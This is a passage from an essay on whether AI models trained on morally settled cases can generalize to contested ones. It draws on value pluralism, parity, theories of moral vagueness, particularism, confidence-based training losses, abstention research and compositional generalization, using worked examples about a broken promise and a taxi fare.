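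In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin similarly argues that political values such as liberty, equality and security can conflict, so that people have to give up some of one to get more of another. Some of these conflicts are easy to resolve. We make children go to school, although this limits their freedom, because we think ignorance is worse. But Berlin denies that all values fit on one scale, which would make moral decision something "a slide rule could, in principle, perform." He thinks even wholly good and rational people with clear ideas could not always reach clear-cut answers. If he is right, more time and better information will not always lead people to agree.

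### An exchange rate for promises

Other pluralists are more optimistic. James Griffin, for example, thinks we can rank very different goods on a single scale even if they share no single value. On this view, plural values can still have definite trade-offs, and a model might learn them.

The simplest definite trade-off is a fixed exchange rate. Let h be the good the woman does by breaking her promise, p the weight of the breach, and r the number of units of breach that one unit of good outweighs. Breaking the promise is then right if and only if

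r × h > p, or equivalently, r > p/h

Suppose the friend has plenty of other helpers on the day the child is drowning. Breaking the promise then weighs only 1, and saving the child does 10 units of good. On the day of the film, the friend has nobody else and must be out by noon, so the breach weighs 10, and the pleasure of the film is worth 1. Since it is right to save the child, r must be greater than 0.1. Since it is wrong to go to the film, r can be at most 10. These two verdicts don't narrow r any further.

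In the interview case, suppose the stranger's chance of a job is worth 4 and the breach weighs 5, because the friend could finish alone but only by midnight. Breaking the promise is then right if r is greater than 1.25. Someone whose r is 1 will keep the promise and someone whose r is 2 will break it, though both give the accepted verdicts about the film and the child. Monists would measure h and p in the same units, so r would be 1 and they could disagree only about the sizes of h and p. But many of the people who disagree about the interview are not monists.

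A learner that has to answer anyway needs some way to choose among the rates that fit. One option is to start with a prior probability for each rate and rule out those that conflict with the labels. Three priors that all sound neutral give very different results:

- If every value of r between 0.1 and 10 is equally likely, the chance that breaking the promise is right is (10 − 1.25) / (10 − 0.1), or 88%.
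- If every value of 1/r in the same range is equally likely, breaking the promise is right when 1/r is below 0.8, and the chance is (0.8 − 0.1) / (10 − 0.1), or 7%.
- If r is as likely to be between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, and equally likely to fall in any two ranges with the same ratio between their ends (a log-uniform prior), the chance is ln(10/1.25) / ln(10/0.1), or 45%.

There is no obvious reason to prefer one of these. The number 1/r describes the same trade-off as r, because it is the amount of good needed to balance one unit of breach.

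Neural networks do not usually start with an explicit prior over exchange rates, but they do have an inductive bias, a tendency to learn one rule over others that fit the training data equally well. Even a very simple classifier has one. Suppose it places its cutoff halfway between the nearest examples on either side. Its verdict on the interview then depends on whether it measures cases by p/h or h/p, even though the labels and the method are the same. With p/h, the child is at 0.1, the film is at 10 and the cutoff is 5.05. The interview, at 1.25, is on the child's side, so the classifier classifies breaking the promise as acceptable. With h/p, the cutoff is again 5.05, but the interview is at 0.8, on the film's side, so it classifies breaking the promise as unacceptable.

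More cases of the same lopsided kind would not help. If breaking a minor promise would save ten children, with h at 100 and p at 1, the accepted verdict shows only that r is greater than 0.01, which we already knew. In general, the labels leave r anywhere in this range:

largest p/h where breaking is right < r ≤ smallest p/h where breaking is wrong

A million cases with ratios below 0.1 or above 10 would not change the range. With any rate in that range, the model could also get a perfect score on another million unseen cases of the same kind.

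### Closer cases that people agree on

Training on less lopsided settled cases, such as the $100 loan from a rich friend and the neighbor's forgotten passport, would narrow the range of r. Suppose that giving the loan money to a food bank would do 3 units of good and failing to repay the friend weighs 6. Almost everyone thinks the woman must repay, so r is at most 2. If taking the neighbor his passport does 4 units of good and missing coffee with a friend weighs 2, the accepted verdict that one should take him the passport means r is greater than 0.5. With r between these bounds, the three priors give more similar answers about the interview.

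| Prior | Chance that breaking the promise is right, given only the film and the child | The same chance after adding the loan and the passport |
|---|---|---|
| Every r equally likely | 88% | 50% |
| Log-uniform | 45% | 34% |
| Every 1/r equally likely | 7% | 20% |

Well-chosen settled cases can therefore make a learner's inductive bias much less important, a benefit that a developer who used only extreme cases would miss. But suppose that people agree about h and p, that each person applies their own exchange rate without mistakes, and that these rates range from 0.8 to 1.8. They will all agree about any case whose ratio p/h is below 0.8 or above 1.8, and disagree about the cases in between. The settled cases can then narrow r to that range but no further. The interview's ratio, 1.25, lies within the range, so people disagree about it and no settled case can decide it.

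Real people make mistakes, however, which makes the reply somewhat stronger. A man might approve of breaking the promise for the interview but agree with everyone else that breaking it would be wrong in a very similar case where the ratio is 1.2. If his exchange rate is fixed, he has made a mistake somewhere, and the settled case gives him a reason to reconsider the interview. More settled cases might resolve the disagreement if everyone's answers to many closely balanced cases scatter around roughly the same rate, but they will not if each person's answers fit a stable rate and the rates differ between people.

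### When there may be no exchange rate

All this assumes that some value of r is correct, and agreement on lopsided cases is poor evidence for that. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues that even if two values are incomparable in the abstract, a "notable" instance of one can plausibly be compared with a "nominal" instance of the other. Saving a child's life is a notable instance of helping someone, and missing an afternoon of carrying boxes is a fairly nominal instance of disloyalty. So we would expect people to agree about the drowning child whether or not any rate also covers the interview.

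Chang also warns against inferring too much from the lack of a common unit. There may be no unit for measuring both justice and mercy, but a state policy of proportional punishment still does more for the state's legitimacy than one merciful decision not to write a parking ticket. Similarly, one of the woman's options could be better than the other even though no formula containing r explains why.

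Some philosophers think the problem goes deeper than units. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's example of a person choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better. If they were equally good, a slightly improved legal career would be better than the musical one, but that seems wrong too. Raz concludes that the careers are incommensurable, by which he means that neither is better and they are not equally good. This is the small-improvement argument, and its general form is:

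1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good either.

Suppose the woman thinks that neither keeping nor breaking her promise would be better, and then learns that the stranger's job pays slightly more. If there is an exchange rate and her options are exactly tied, r must be 1.25, and raising h from 4 to 4.01 would make breaking the promise right. If the extra pay does not settle the matter, her options were not exactly tied, and if she was right that neither was better, no fixed exchange rate describes her choice.

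But she may not know the rate. With the log-uniform prior and only the verdicts on the film and the child, raising h to 4.01 increases the chance that breaking the promise is right by about 0.05 percentage points. A small improvement wouldn't sway anyone that uncertain about r, even if r existed. Other philosophers attribute the same reaction to vagueness in the word "better." Raz's argument therefore makes it plausible that some options are incommensurable, but it doesn't rule out a rate we haven't found.

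Raz also argues that refusing to measure companionship against money is part of what makes someone capable of companionship. Most people would be indignant if someone offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, but Raz does not think this shows that companionship is worth more than any amount of money. Friendship may be similar, and the woman's friend might be hurt to learn that she had calculated how much good would justify letting her down. Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

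In *The possibility of parity* (2002), Chang proposes that besides being better than, worse than or equally as good as another thing, something can be "on a par" with it. She calls this fourth relation parity. Mozart and Michelangelo, for example, may be on a par in creativity, since neither seems more creative and their work is too different for them to be exactly equal.

Chang also argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity. Her argument uses an imagined series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference in one respect cannot make comparable things incomparable, so every sculptor in the series must be comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo. Critics doubt that we can rely on this intuition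 about small differences over a long series.

Parity is hard to represent in a common training method. Developers often collect people's choices between pairs of answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives each answer a single score. The answer with the higher score counts as better, and if the scores are equal, any improvement to one answer breaks the tie, so no pair of scores can represent parity. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that intervals of value are also incompatible with parity, so giving each answer a range of scores may not solve the problem. The forum post *Understanding incomparability versus incommensurability in relation to RLHF*, which discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, assumes that better, worse and equal are the only basic relations.

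If no exchange rate or other ranking covers the interview, the easy and hard cases do not meet the condition that one labeling rule cover both. The verdicts on the film and the child might follow from principles such as "a great good justifies a minor breach," which do not apply when both the good and the breach are moderate. A model trained on those verdicts would still give an answer about the interview, but nothing in its training data would make that answer correct.

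Parity is less of a problem, because a rule could cover all the cases if it allowed a third verdict, that either choice is permissible. Wlodek Rabinowicz defines two things as on a par, roughly, if it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. Some settled cases are of this kind. For example, almost everyone would agree that a man with a free Saturday may either visit a lonely uncle or volunteer at a food bank. Training on such cases would show a model that it can give this verdict, but would not determine whether the verdict applies to the interview.

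Raz thinks that reasons often leave several options open, and that we then simply choose one. If that is true of the interview case, a moral judge that told the woman to break her promise would be making her choice for her. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether choosing without a further reason is good enough in moral cases. It seems fine when someone picks a banana over a pear, but a friend left to move alone will probably want a better explanation.

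### Trade-offs in code and rates that nobody can state

Defenders of the analogy can point out that verifiable tasks also involve trade-offs. A programmer might be able to make a function 5% faster by making it harder to read, and tests that check only the function's output cannot determine whether this is worthwhile. Models still write a great deal of useful code, so conflicts between values evidently do not prevent a model from being useful.

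But the success of these models is weak evidence that they learned the trade-offs from the tests. Code with any balance of speed and clarity can pass, so a model trained only on passing tests would face the same problem as one trained on the film and the child. Programmers can address this by requiring a response within 200 milliseconds, following a style guide, or measuring how long a colleague later takes to fix a bug. A user who dislikes the balance can also ask for another version. The studies on mathematics, science and chess scored answers as right or wrong, so they did not test whether models can learn such trade-offs.

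A more promising reply is that people may share exchange rates they cannot state. Pluralists often appeal to practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for the ability to judge particular cases well. Thomas Nagel says it shows in a person's individual decisions over time rather than in general principles. If wise people weigh loyalty and welfare in roughly the same way, their decisions contain information about r that no philosopher has written down.

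Pretraining text may contain much of that information. People write about which excuses they accepted from a friend, which they resented, and when they felt they had to apologize. To predict such text well, a model may have to represent roughly how good an excuse a given breach requires. The settled cases would then only have to elicit this knowledge, much as a few easy science questions seem to elicit a model's existing knowledge of harder ones. The model's inductive bias would come from a vast record of human judgment, a much better source than the choice between p/h and h/p.

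Whether this works depends on why people disagree about the interview. If they have roughly the same rate but misjudge how much the stranger needs the job or how much the friend is relying on the woman, a model with better estimates of h and p could improve on their verdicts. If their rates differ, the text contains many rates, and the settled labels fit all of them. The model might then adopt the most common rate, or the rate of people who write a lot online. Even a rate that nearly everyone shared could reflect a bias. Appealing to practical wisdom does not help much here, because pluralists have struggled to explain what the wise person detects, and it is hard to check whether a model detects it too.

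Developers could at least test whether a model trades values off at a stable rate. They could vary the stakes of the interview and the harm to the friend, record where the verdict changes, and repeat this with different wordings and with several copies of the model finetuned separately on the same settled cases. If the copies changed their verdicts at very different points, the answer about the interview would depend on chance differences in training. If they all changed at about the same point, pretraining probably gave them a common rate, which the developers could compare with the rates of people whose judgment they trust.

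## Moral indeterminacy and models that must give an answer

A model that trades values off at a stable rate still has to draw the line between right and wrong somewhere, and there may be no exact place where it belongs. Suppose the buses stop running while the woman is on her way to help her friend move, and only a taxi would get her there on time. Almost everyone would say she must pay the fare if it is $5 and need not if it is $5,000. But no particular fare seems to be the most her promise requires her to pay.

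*Vague Value* (Dougherty, 2013) illustrates moral vagueness with a similar case, a taxi to a restaurant at 7 pm. A term is vague if it has borderline cases, and "must" seems to have them here. Most moral theories allow for some limit to what a promise can require, but few specify exactly where it is. There would be no borderline cases if people always had to produce as much pleasure as possible and amounts of pleasure were perfectly precise.

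Suppose the woman clearly must pay any fare below $50 and clearly need not pay any fare above $150. Philosophers have three main accounts of the fares in between.

### A boundary that nobody can find

Epistemicists think there is an exact maximum, perhaps $83.17, and we just don't know it. Wright's critical discussion of this view, *The Epistemic Conception of Vagueness* (1995), lists what we usually take as signs that a question has no answer: people hesitate even with all the relevant information, they disagree irreconcilably, or they agree that any clear verdict would be out of place. Epistemicists take all of these as signs of ignorance.

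Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, attributes our ignorance of a vague word's exact boundary to how words get their meaning. The number of hairs that separates "bald" from "not bald" depends on how people use the word "bald". If they used it slightly differently, the number would change without anyone noticing, so even a correct guess would not be knowledge.

On this account, a contested case of this kind is merely hard. Every fare has a correct label, so a model's label for $80 is right or wrong, just as its label for $5 is. But this would help a developer little, because training on the clear fares would not locate the maximum, and nobody could check whether a model had found it.

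Dougherty points out that an unknowable maximum could not guide anyone's action, and some philosophers think moral facts must be able to guide action. Constantinescu similarly argues in *Moral Vagueness* that a reason for someone to act must be able to form part of a justification she could come to know, at least if she reasoned as well as possible. Dougherty adds that if a single cent can separate a permissible act from a wrong one, the difference between them may matter less than we thought. Hawthorne (2022) defends epistemicism in *Moral Vagueness and Epistemicism*, arguing that several recent objections to applying it to ethics fail.

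### Gaps in language or in morality

Supervaluationists think our use of "must" doesn't set an exact maximum. Many maximums fit everything we say about promises, and each is an admissible way of making the word precise. "She must pay" is true if it is true on every admissible maximum, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If the admissible maximums range from $50 to $150, the sentence is true for a fare of $30 and false for a fare of $300. For a fare of $80 it is neither, because it is true on a maximum of $100 and false on a maximum of $60.

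The philosopher Hartry Field gives a non-moral example of such a gap in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, in which people use "heavier" without distinguishing mass from weight. If a rock on the moon has more mass than a rock on earth but weighs less, there is no determinate fact about which is "heavier" in their sense.

Some claims about borderline fares are true on every admissible view of the maximum the woman must pay. For example, if she must pay the fare when it is $80, she must also pay it when it is $70. Developers could therefore test whether a model's verdicts are consistent with each other even where no single verdict is correct.

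Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, argues that this account suits "bald" better than "permissible," at least if there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. She imagines a couple agonizing over whether an abortion at 150 days would be permissible. A linguistic anthropologist gives them surveys of how their community uses the word "permissible." From the data, they conclude that the abortion counts as permissible on every meaning consistent with this usage. If small differences in usage changed what the word refers to, the surveys could settle their question, which Schoenfield finds implausible.

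Language models make Schoenfield's example less fanciful, because pretraining gives them a much larger record of usage than any survey does. If she is right, a model can learn from that record how people use moral words, but the record alone cannot resolve a moral question.

Suppose instead that small differences in usage do not change what "permissible" refers to. Something about morality must then keep its reference fixed. Schoenfield argues that if borderline cases remain, even someone who knew everything and spoke a perfect language would face them. The vagueness would be in the moral facts themselves. Russ Shafer-Landau had defended this kind of position in *Vagueness, Borderline Cases and Moral Realism* (1995), arguing that moral properties are real but that it is indeterminate whether some acts have them.

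Schoenfield reaches her conclusion by eliminating the alternatives rather than by defending vague facts directly. She accepts that people who find such facts incredible might instead give up moral realism or deny that morality is vague. Others dispute how she rules out the alternatives. *Moral realism and semantic accounts of moral vagueness* (2019) objects that she assumes linguistic data could resolve the borderline cases. Sud (2019), in *Moral Vagueness as Semantic Vagueness*, argues that if "wrong" gets its reference from its role in practical reasoning, its reference can stay the same when usage shifts, even if its vagueness is purely linguistic. Sud acknowledges that a realist who takes this view must accept many precise moral properties, "wrong₁," "wrong₂" and so on, with no fact about which of them "wrong" refers to.

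If either the supervaluationists or Schoenfield is right about the $80 fare, the correct output is that there is no determinate answer. The two accounts differ on whether a developer could remove the indeterminacy. If it comes from our language, as supervaluationists hold, the developer could remove it by stipulating that a promise requires spending up to one day's wages, provided that users knew about the stipulation. If it is in morality itself, as Schoenfield holds, the stipulation would change what the words mean but leave the original moral question without a determinate answer.

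### Core and penumbra

H. L. A. Hart described a similar gap in law in 1958. A rule that forbids vehicles in a park plainly covers cars, which belong to its core of settled meaning. But bicycles and roller skates fall into what Hart called the penumbra, where judges have to decide what the rule ought to cover in light of its aims. Dworkin thought that even such cases almost always have right answers.

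If Hart's picture also fits ethics, settled cases are the core, and a model that answers a question from the penumbra is making a choice. The model lacks a judge's authority to make that choice binding. If it answers in the same tone it uses for core cases, users will probably think it found the answer rather than chose it. And if millions of people consult the same model, its choices could gradually change how people use moral words.

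### Disputes in which nobody is mistaken

Vagueness does not obviously explain why people keep disagreeing. Two people who look at a one-year-old cat will soon agree that it is a borderline kitten, so we might expect ideal moral judges to agree when a moral issue is vague. Dougherty discusses this objection in *Vagueness and Indeterminacy in Ethics*, along with some realists' reply that two people who think a case is vague may fail to agree on a verdict without disagreeing, because neither asserts what the other denies.

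The reply fits the taxi case better than the job interview case. Many people have no firm view about an $80 fare, but people who disagree about the interview may well sincerely give opposite verdicts. If the interview case is indeterminate, both sides are wrong, and a developer would need a good reason to overrule them both.

Relativists can say that neither side is wrong. In *Faultless Disagreement* (2004), Max Kölbel argues that one person can believe something and another deny it without either making a mistake. Taste is the usual example, as when two people dispute whether licorice is delicious. In ethics, "she must keep her promise" might be true by the standards of someone who gives loyalty great weight and false by those of someone who gives it less. Critics ask what the two still disagree about if each is right by their own standards.

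On this view, "no determinate answer" would also be the wrong output, because the question has an answer once we specify whose standards apply. Training data would have to record whose standards each label reflects. But settled cases would not teach a model that this information matters, because everyone's standards give the same verdict on them.

### Two labels for three kinds of case

*Vagueness, Response-Dependence and Rule-Following* (2005) describes a view of vagueness that sounds much like supervised learning. We learn to call a man bald if he looks enough like certain clear examples, and not bald if he looks enough like others. In borderline cases, this training doesn't give us enough instruction. A person can decline to classify such a case, but a two-way classifier has to divide its probability between its two labels.

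Consider a simple classifier that estimates whether the woman must pay a fare of c dollars:

P(must pay) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(c − m)))

The parameter m is the fare at which the classifier gives both answers the same probability, and k determines how sharply the probability changes around m. Suppose all the training fares are below $50 or above $150, and m is $100. Raising k brings every training prediction closer to its correct label, so further training tends to raise k unless the developer limits it. When k is 0.02, the classifier gives a probability of 60% that she must pay $80. When k is 0.2, the probability is 98%. Training on clear cases has made the classifier almost certain about a borderline one, although none of the labels concerned fares between $50 and $150.

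A developer could prevent this by keeping k small, so that the classifier stays near 50% on borderline fares. But a probability of 0.5 is ambiguous. Williams's *Indeterminate Oughts* distinguishes cases in which an agent ought to do something but cannot know what from cases in which what she ought to do is indeterminate. The woman might be unsure whether she promised to come on Saturday or Sunday, or she might know everything relevant and face an $80 fare. A classifier could reasonably output 0.5 in both cases, even though she should check her messages only in the first.

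Field suggests a way to represent the difference. Someone who regards a claim as indeterminate can have little confidence in either the claim or its negation, so that the two degrees of belief add up to less than 1. A two-way classifier cannot represent this, because its two probabilities always add up to 1.

Adding a third label, "no determinate answer," and training on cases that people agree are borderline would introduce another unclear boundary. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, quotes Michael Dummett's example of hills and mountains. If we call everything in between an "eminence," some things will be neither definitely hills nor definitely eminences. Wright's title shows that he doubts where this line of thought leads, but people who label data still face a practical problem, because they probably cannot say where "borderline" begins if they cannot say where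 "must pay" ends.

The third label can be useful even if its boundaries are vague, since those of "must pay" are vague too. A greater difficulty is that people would agree more readily that the label fits the $80 taxi than that it fits the interview. A model trained on agreed borderline cases would still have to generalize from those settled cases to judge whether the interview is borderline too.

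### A training method that rewards confidence

The auxiliary confidence loss, which Burns and colleagues developed for weak-to-strong generalization, could make the problem worse. A loss is the quantity that training tries to reduce. Theirs has two parts:

L = (1 − α) · CE(f(x), f_w(x)) + α · CE(f(x), f̂(x))

For an example x, f(x) is the student's probability for one of two labels and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that is smallest when the student's probability matches the target. The second target, f̂(x), is 1 if the student's own prediction exceeds a threshold t and 0 otherwise. Over the first fifth of training, the weight α rises from 0 to its maximum, which is 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

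This has the same effect as training the student on a weighted average of the two targets. Suppose the supervisor gives a true statement a probability of 0.4, the student gives it 0.7, t is 0.5 and α is 0.75. The combined target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so the student becomes more confident in the right answer despite the supervisor's mistake. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this method raised the median share of the performance gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The benefit is less clear for smaller models, where EleutherAI found that the method beat ordinary training on 16 of 21 datasets but the average improvement was not statistically significant.

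The method helps because the student often already leans toward a correct answer. If a question has no correct answer, the same calculation turns a slight leaning into a confident answer. Suppose the supervisor gives "she must pay $80" a probability of 0.5. The student's target is then 0.875 if the student gives it 0.52, but 0.125 if the student gives it 0.48. A difference of 0.04, which might depend on the wording of the question, becomes a difference of 0.75.

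The threshold adds to the pressure to choose one of two labels. Burns and colleagues adjusted it so that half of the examples in each batch were above it. That was reasonable for their language datasets, which they had balanced between two labels, but it doesn't allow for examples that belong to neither. They even converted ANLI, which has three labels, to this format. In ANLI, a second sentence can follow from the first, contradict it or do neither, and they grouped the last two together. Every example still had a correct label after the grouping, but neither label would be correct for an indeterminate moral case.

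The confidence loss does not always force verdicts on contested cases. If a developer trains only on settled cases, the loss acts directly only on those, where more confidence is usually harmless. The danger is greater if the training set also includes contested cases with people's divided opinions as weak labels. The developer could leave out the second part of the loss for those cases, but would first have to identify them. An epistemicist would object less, since on that view every case has an answer. But a student that becomes 87.5% confident because it started at 52% has learned nothing more about where the boundary is.

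### Telling ignorance from indeterminacy

Researchers often try to separate a model's ignorance from ambiguity in the question by training several copies and comparing their answers:

uncertainty of the average answer = average uncertainty of each copy + disagreement between copies

If every copy gives both answers a probability of 0.5, all the uncertainty is in the first term on the right, and researchers attribute it to the question. If the copies confidently contradict each other, the uncertainty is in the second term, and researchers attribute it to the models' ignorance.

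Copies trained only on clear fares could easily mislead them. Three copies might draw sharp lines at $60, $90 and $120, all of which fit the training data. They would then confidently disagree about $80, and the method would classify the case as ignorance even if there were nothing to know. A developer could instead adopt the supervaluationists' rule and accept a verdict only when every copy agrees. But copies with the same inductive bias might all draw the line at $100 and agree on a verdict that nothing supports.

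The method also has trouble with factual questions. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) tested measures of uncertainty on questions with more than one correct answer. Measures that had worked well on unambiguous questions, including comparisons between several models, did little better than chance on these.

A model could also abstain, but common ways of training and testing models discourage this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know," so a model scores better by guessing. They propose stating a confidence threshold T in the question, giving 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for abstaining, and deducting T/(1 − T) points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the model is more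 than 75% likely to be right. This scoring encourages a model to admit ignorance, but it still needs an answer key, and for an indeterminate case the key would have to list "no determinate answer" as correct.

Training models to reason may not help them recognize when to decline a question. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions they should decline to answer, including ones with unknown answers, missing information or false premises. Training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science. Those models are more than a year old, and newer ones may do better. Still, practice on problems that always have an answer could plausibly train a model to answer even when it should decline.

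In *Expressivism and moral vagueness*, Gamester (2025) explains indeterminacy as resistance to inquiry. This suggests testing models as we would people, by giving them more information and time and checking whether their verdict on a case settles. If the verdict settles for good reasons, the earlier uncertainty was probably ignorance. If it doesn't settle, the case may be indeterminate, or it may have a boundary that nobody can discover. The test cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but a model should avoid a confident verdict in both cases.

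The woman still has to decide whether to take the taxi. Williams treats this as a challenge for any theory of indeterminacy, which has to offer guidance to people who must act. A model could tell her that there may be no fact about whether she must pay $80, but that paying is certainly permissible if she can afford it, wherever the boundary lies. The interview case is harder because some people think keeping the promise would wrong the stranger and others think breaking it would wrong her friend, so she may have no clearly permissible option.

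## Moral reasons that change with context

Seven times eight is 56 whether it appears on a flash card or as one of the hundred small products needed to multiply two ten-digit numbers. Similarly, once someone has proved a lemma, a minor result used to prove a larger one, no additional premise can undo it. This is a large part of why a model can often get from easy mathematics to hard mathematics. A model that gets the small steps right and keeps track of them can solve much longer problems than any in its training data.

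Moral reasoning has no such guarantee. The woman's promise to help her friend move is a reason to go. But suppose the friend got the promise by threatening to post private photos of her. Most people would then say that the promise gives her no reason to go, so one new fact has removed the reason. Logicians call reasoning monotonic if adding premises never removes a conclusion. Everyday moral reasoning, unlike mathematical proof, is not monotonic. A model might therefore learn from settled cases how strong a reason a promise gives, and still be wrong about its strength in a contested case with other features.

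### Reasons that disappear or change sides

In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), Jonathan Dancy defends holism about reasons, the view that a feature which counts for an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. This goes further than the familiar point that reasons can be outweighed. Björnsson (2019) separates the two ideas in *Contextualism in Ethics*. Some contexts make it permissible to break a promise. More radically, context may determine whether the fact that an act breaks a promise counts against it at all. Ross accepted only the less radical idea. He thought a promise always has some weight, though how much can vary.

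Dancy distinguishes a reason from the conditions that allow it to be one. The woman's reason to go is that she promised. Dancy calls the fact that nobody forced her to promise an enabler. Without it the promise would not give her a reason to go, but it is not a further reason itself. Other features can strengthen or weaken a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) uses the example of a funny remark. Its humor is normally a reason to make it, and a stronger one if the mood is too somber, but may be no reason at all if the remark is also offensive.

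The same consideration can also count for one act and against another. Pleasure usually counts in favor of an act, but *Particular Reasons* (Berker 2007) describes a man called Tyler who tortures a cat for fun. According to holists, Tyler's pleasure counts against the act. A utilitarian would say that the pleasure still counts in favor, but that the cat's pain outweighs it. Both conclude that Tyler acts wrongly, so a model could not learn from the label "wrong" which of them is right about the pleasure.

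Dancy uses holism to support particularism, a claim about principles. In one formulation, quoted in PhilPapers' *moral particularism*, the claim is that moral thought "in no way depends" on a suitable supply of principles. Berker discusses a more precise version, which holds that no finite number of finite, exceptionless principles could capture all moral truths.

Dancy has conceded that a few reasons may always count the same way, probably including the intentional infliction of undeserved pain. Garrett Cullity defends a weak particularism in *Particularism and Moral Theory* (Cullity and Holton, 2018), on which some features vary in what they count for and others do not. This compromise is plausible, but it would make settled cases a misleading sample if many of them are settled because they involve invariable features, such as cruelty for amusement. A model trained on such cases could get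 every one right by treating all moral features as fixed, and then make mistakes in cases where the features vary.

### The additive fallacy

Philosophers often test whether a feature matters by comparing two cases that differ only in that feature. James Rachels applied this method to killing and letting die. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bathtub. Jones plans to do the same to his own cousin, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and lets him die. Rachels thought Smith's behavior was no worse than Jones's, and concluded that killing is not in itself worse than letting die.

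Shelly Kagan objected in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988) that one pair of cases cannot support this conclusion. The inference assumes that each feature adds a separate amount to the moral status of an act, so that a feature which makes no difference in one pair makes no difference in any. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* reports two of his objections. First, someone could describe another pair in which killing seems far worse than letting die, and the same reasoning would then prove the opposite. Second, it is unclear why features should combine by addition rather than, say, multiplication. If one feature multiplies the effect of another, it makes no difference when the other is absent.

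Frances Kamm's principle of contextual interaction holds that a feature may have an effect in one setting that it lacks in another, because it interacts with whatever else is there. Kamm still looks for exact principles that describe how the features of killing, letting die and similar acts interact, so she is not a particularist.

Kagan's objection applies to an attractive method of building moral training data, in which developers change one detail of a story and record whether the verdict changes. Each pair of stories shows how the detail affects the verdict in only one context. To learn its effect in other contexts, developers have to vary the rest of the story too.

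Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, thinks that philosophers have overestimated what additivity rules out. Consider the view, inspired by Kant, that happiness makes things better if the happy person is virtuous and worse if the person is vicious. This seems to conflict with the rule

v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y)

where v is the value of a proposition's being true. But that rule cannot be right anyway. If Y is the same proposition as X, it gives v(X) = 2v(X), so everything has a value of zero. The mistake is to count whatever X and Y have in common twice. Brown's corrected rule is

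v(X and Y) = v(X) + v(Y or not-X)

in which the last term covers only what Y adds to X. The view about happiness is consistent with this rule, and so is almost any other evaluation of complete situations.

If Brown is right, whether morality is additive depends partly on how we list moral considerations. We can list "pleasure in another's suffering" as a separate item with its own negative value and still add up the values. But this does not make the learning problem easier, because the model still has to learn the new item's value, and there may be a great many such items.

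### How many interactions there could be

Suppose a case can have n features, with xᵢ equal to 1 if feature i is present and 0 if it is absent. An additive model gives an act the score

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and classifies it as permissible if the score is above zero. Apart from the constant w₀, the model has n weights. To allow for interactions, we add a term for every combination of two or more features, such as w₁₂x₁x₂, which has an effect only if features 1 and 2 are both present. There are 2ⁿ combinations in all. Subtracting the empty one and the n single features leaves

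2ⁿ − n − 1

interaction terms. With ten features, there are 10 weights and 1,013 possible interactions.

Suppose the settled cases each add only one or two of these features to an ordinary background. Even if people could tell us the exact score of every such case, we could learn only the constant, the 10 weights and the 45 two-way interactions. The other 968 terms are zero in these cases because each needs at least three features to be present. A contested case with six of the features would involve 42 of those untested terms.

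Verdicts also contain less information than scores. Suppose that an agent's pleasure is worth 2, harming an animal is worth −5, and enjoying the harm adds an interaction of −4. Torturing a cat for fun then scores −7, or −3 without the interaction. It is wrong either way, so the verdict doesn't show whether the interaction exists. Now suppose a hunter shoots deer for sport and thereby protects a young forest, a benefit worth 4. Without the interaction, the hunt scores 4 + 2 − 5 = 1 and is permissible. With it, the hunt scores −3 and is wrong. Part of the real disagreement about sport hunting is over whether the hunter's enjoyment helps to justify it or makes it worse.

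A developer could learn more by asking for comparisons as well as verdicts. Most people would probably agree that hurting a cat for fun is worse than hurting it equally badly out of carelessness. That judgment gives evidence about how motives and pleasure matter, which labeling both acts "wrong" does not. It would not settle whether the hunter's pleasure, which may come more from the chase than from the animal's death, is morally similar to Tyler's.

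### Whether neural networks combine what they have learned

Research on compositional generalization gives some idea of how models handle unfamiliar combinations of familiar parts. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained recurrent neural networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they split the commands randomly between training and testing, the networks got over 99% of the new ones right. But networks trained on many combinations of other verbs, and on "jump" only by itself, got only about 1% of the combinations with "jump" right. These included "jump twice," which any child who understands "walk twice" and "jump" can work out.

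Nouha Dziri and colleagues found a similar weakness in much larger models in *Faith and Fate* (2023). GPT-4 correctly answered 59% of problems multiplying two three-digit numbers, but almost none with four-digit numbers. The researchers argued that the models often matched pieces of a calculation to pieces they had seen in training instead of applying a general procedure, and that small errors accumulated over many steps.

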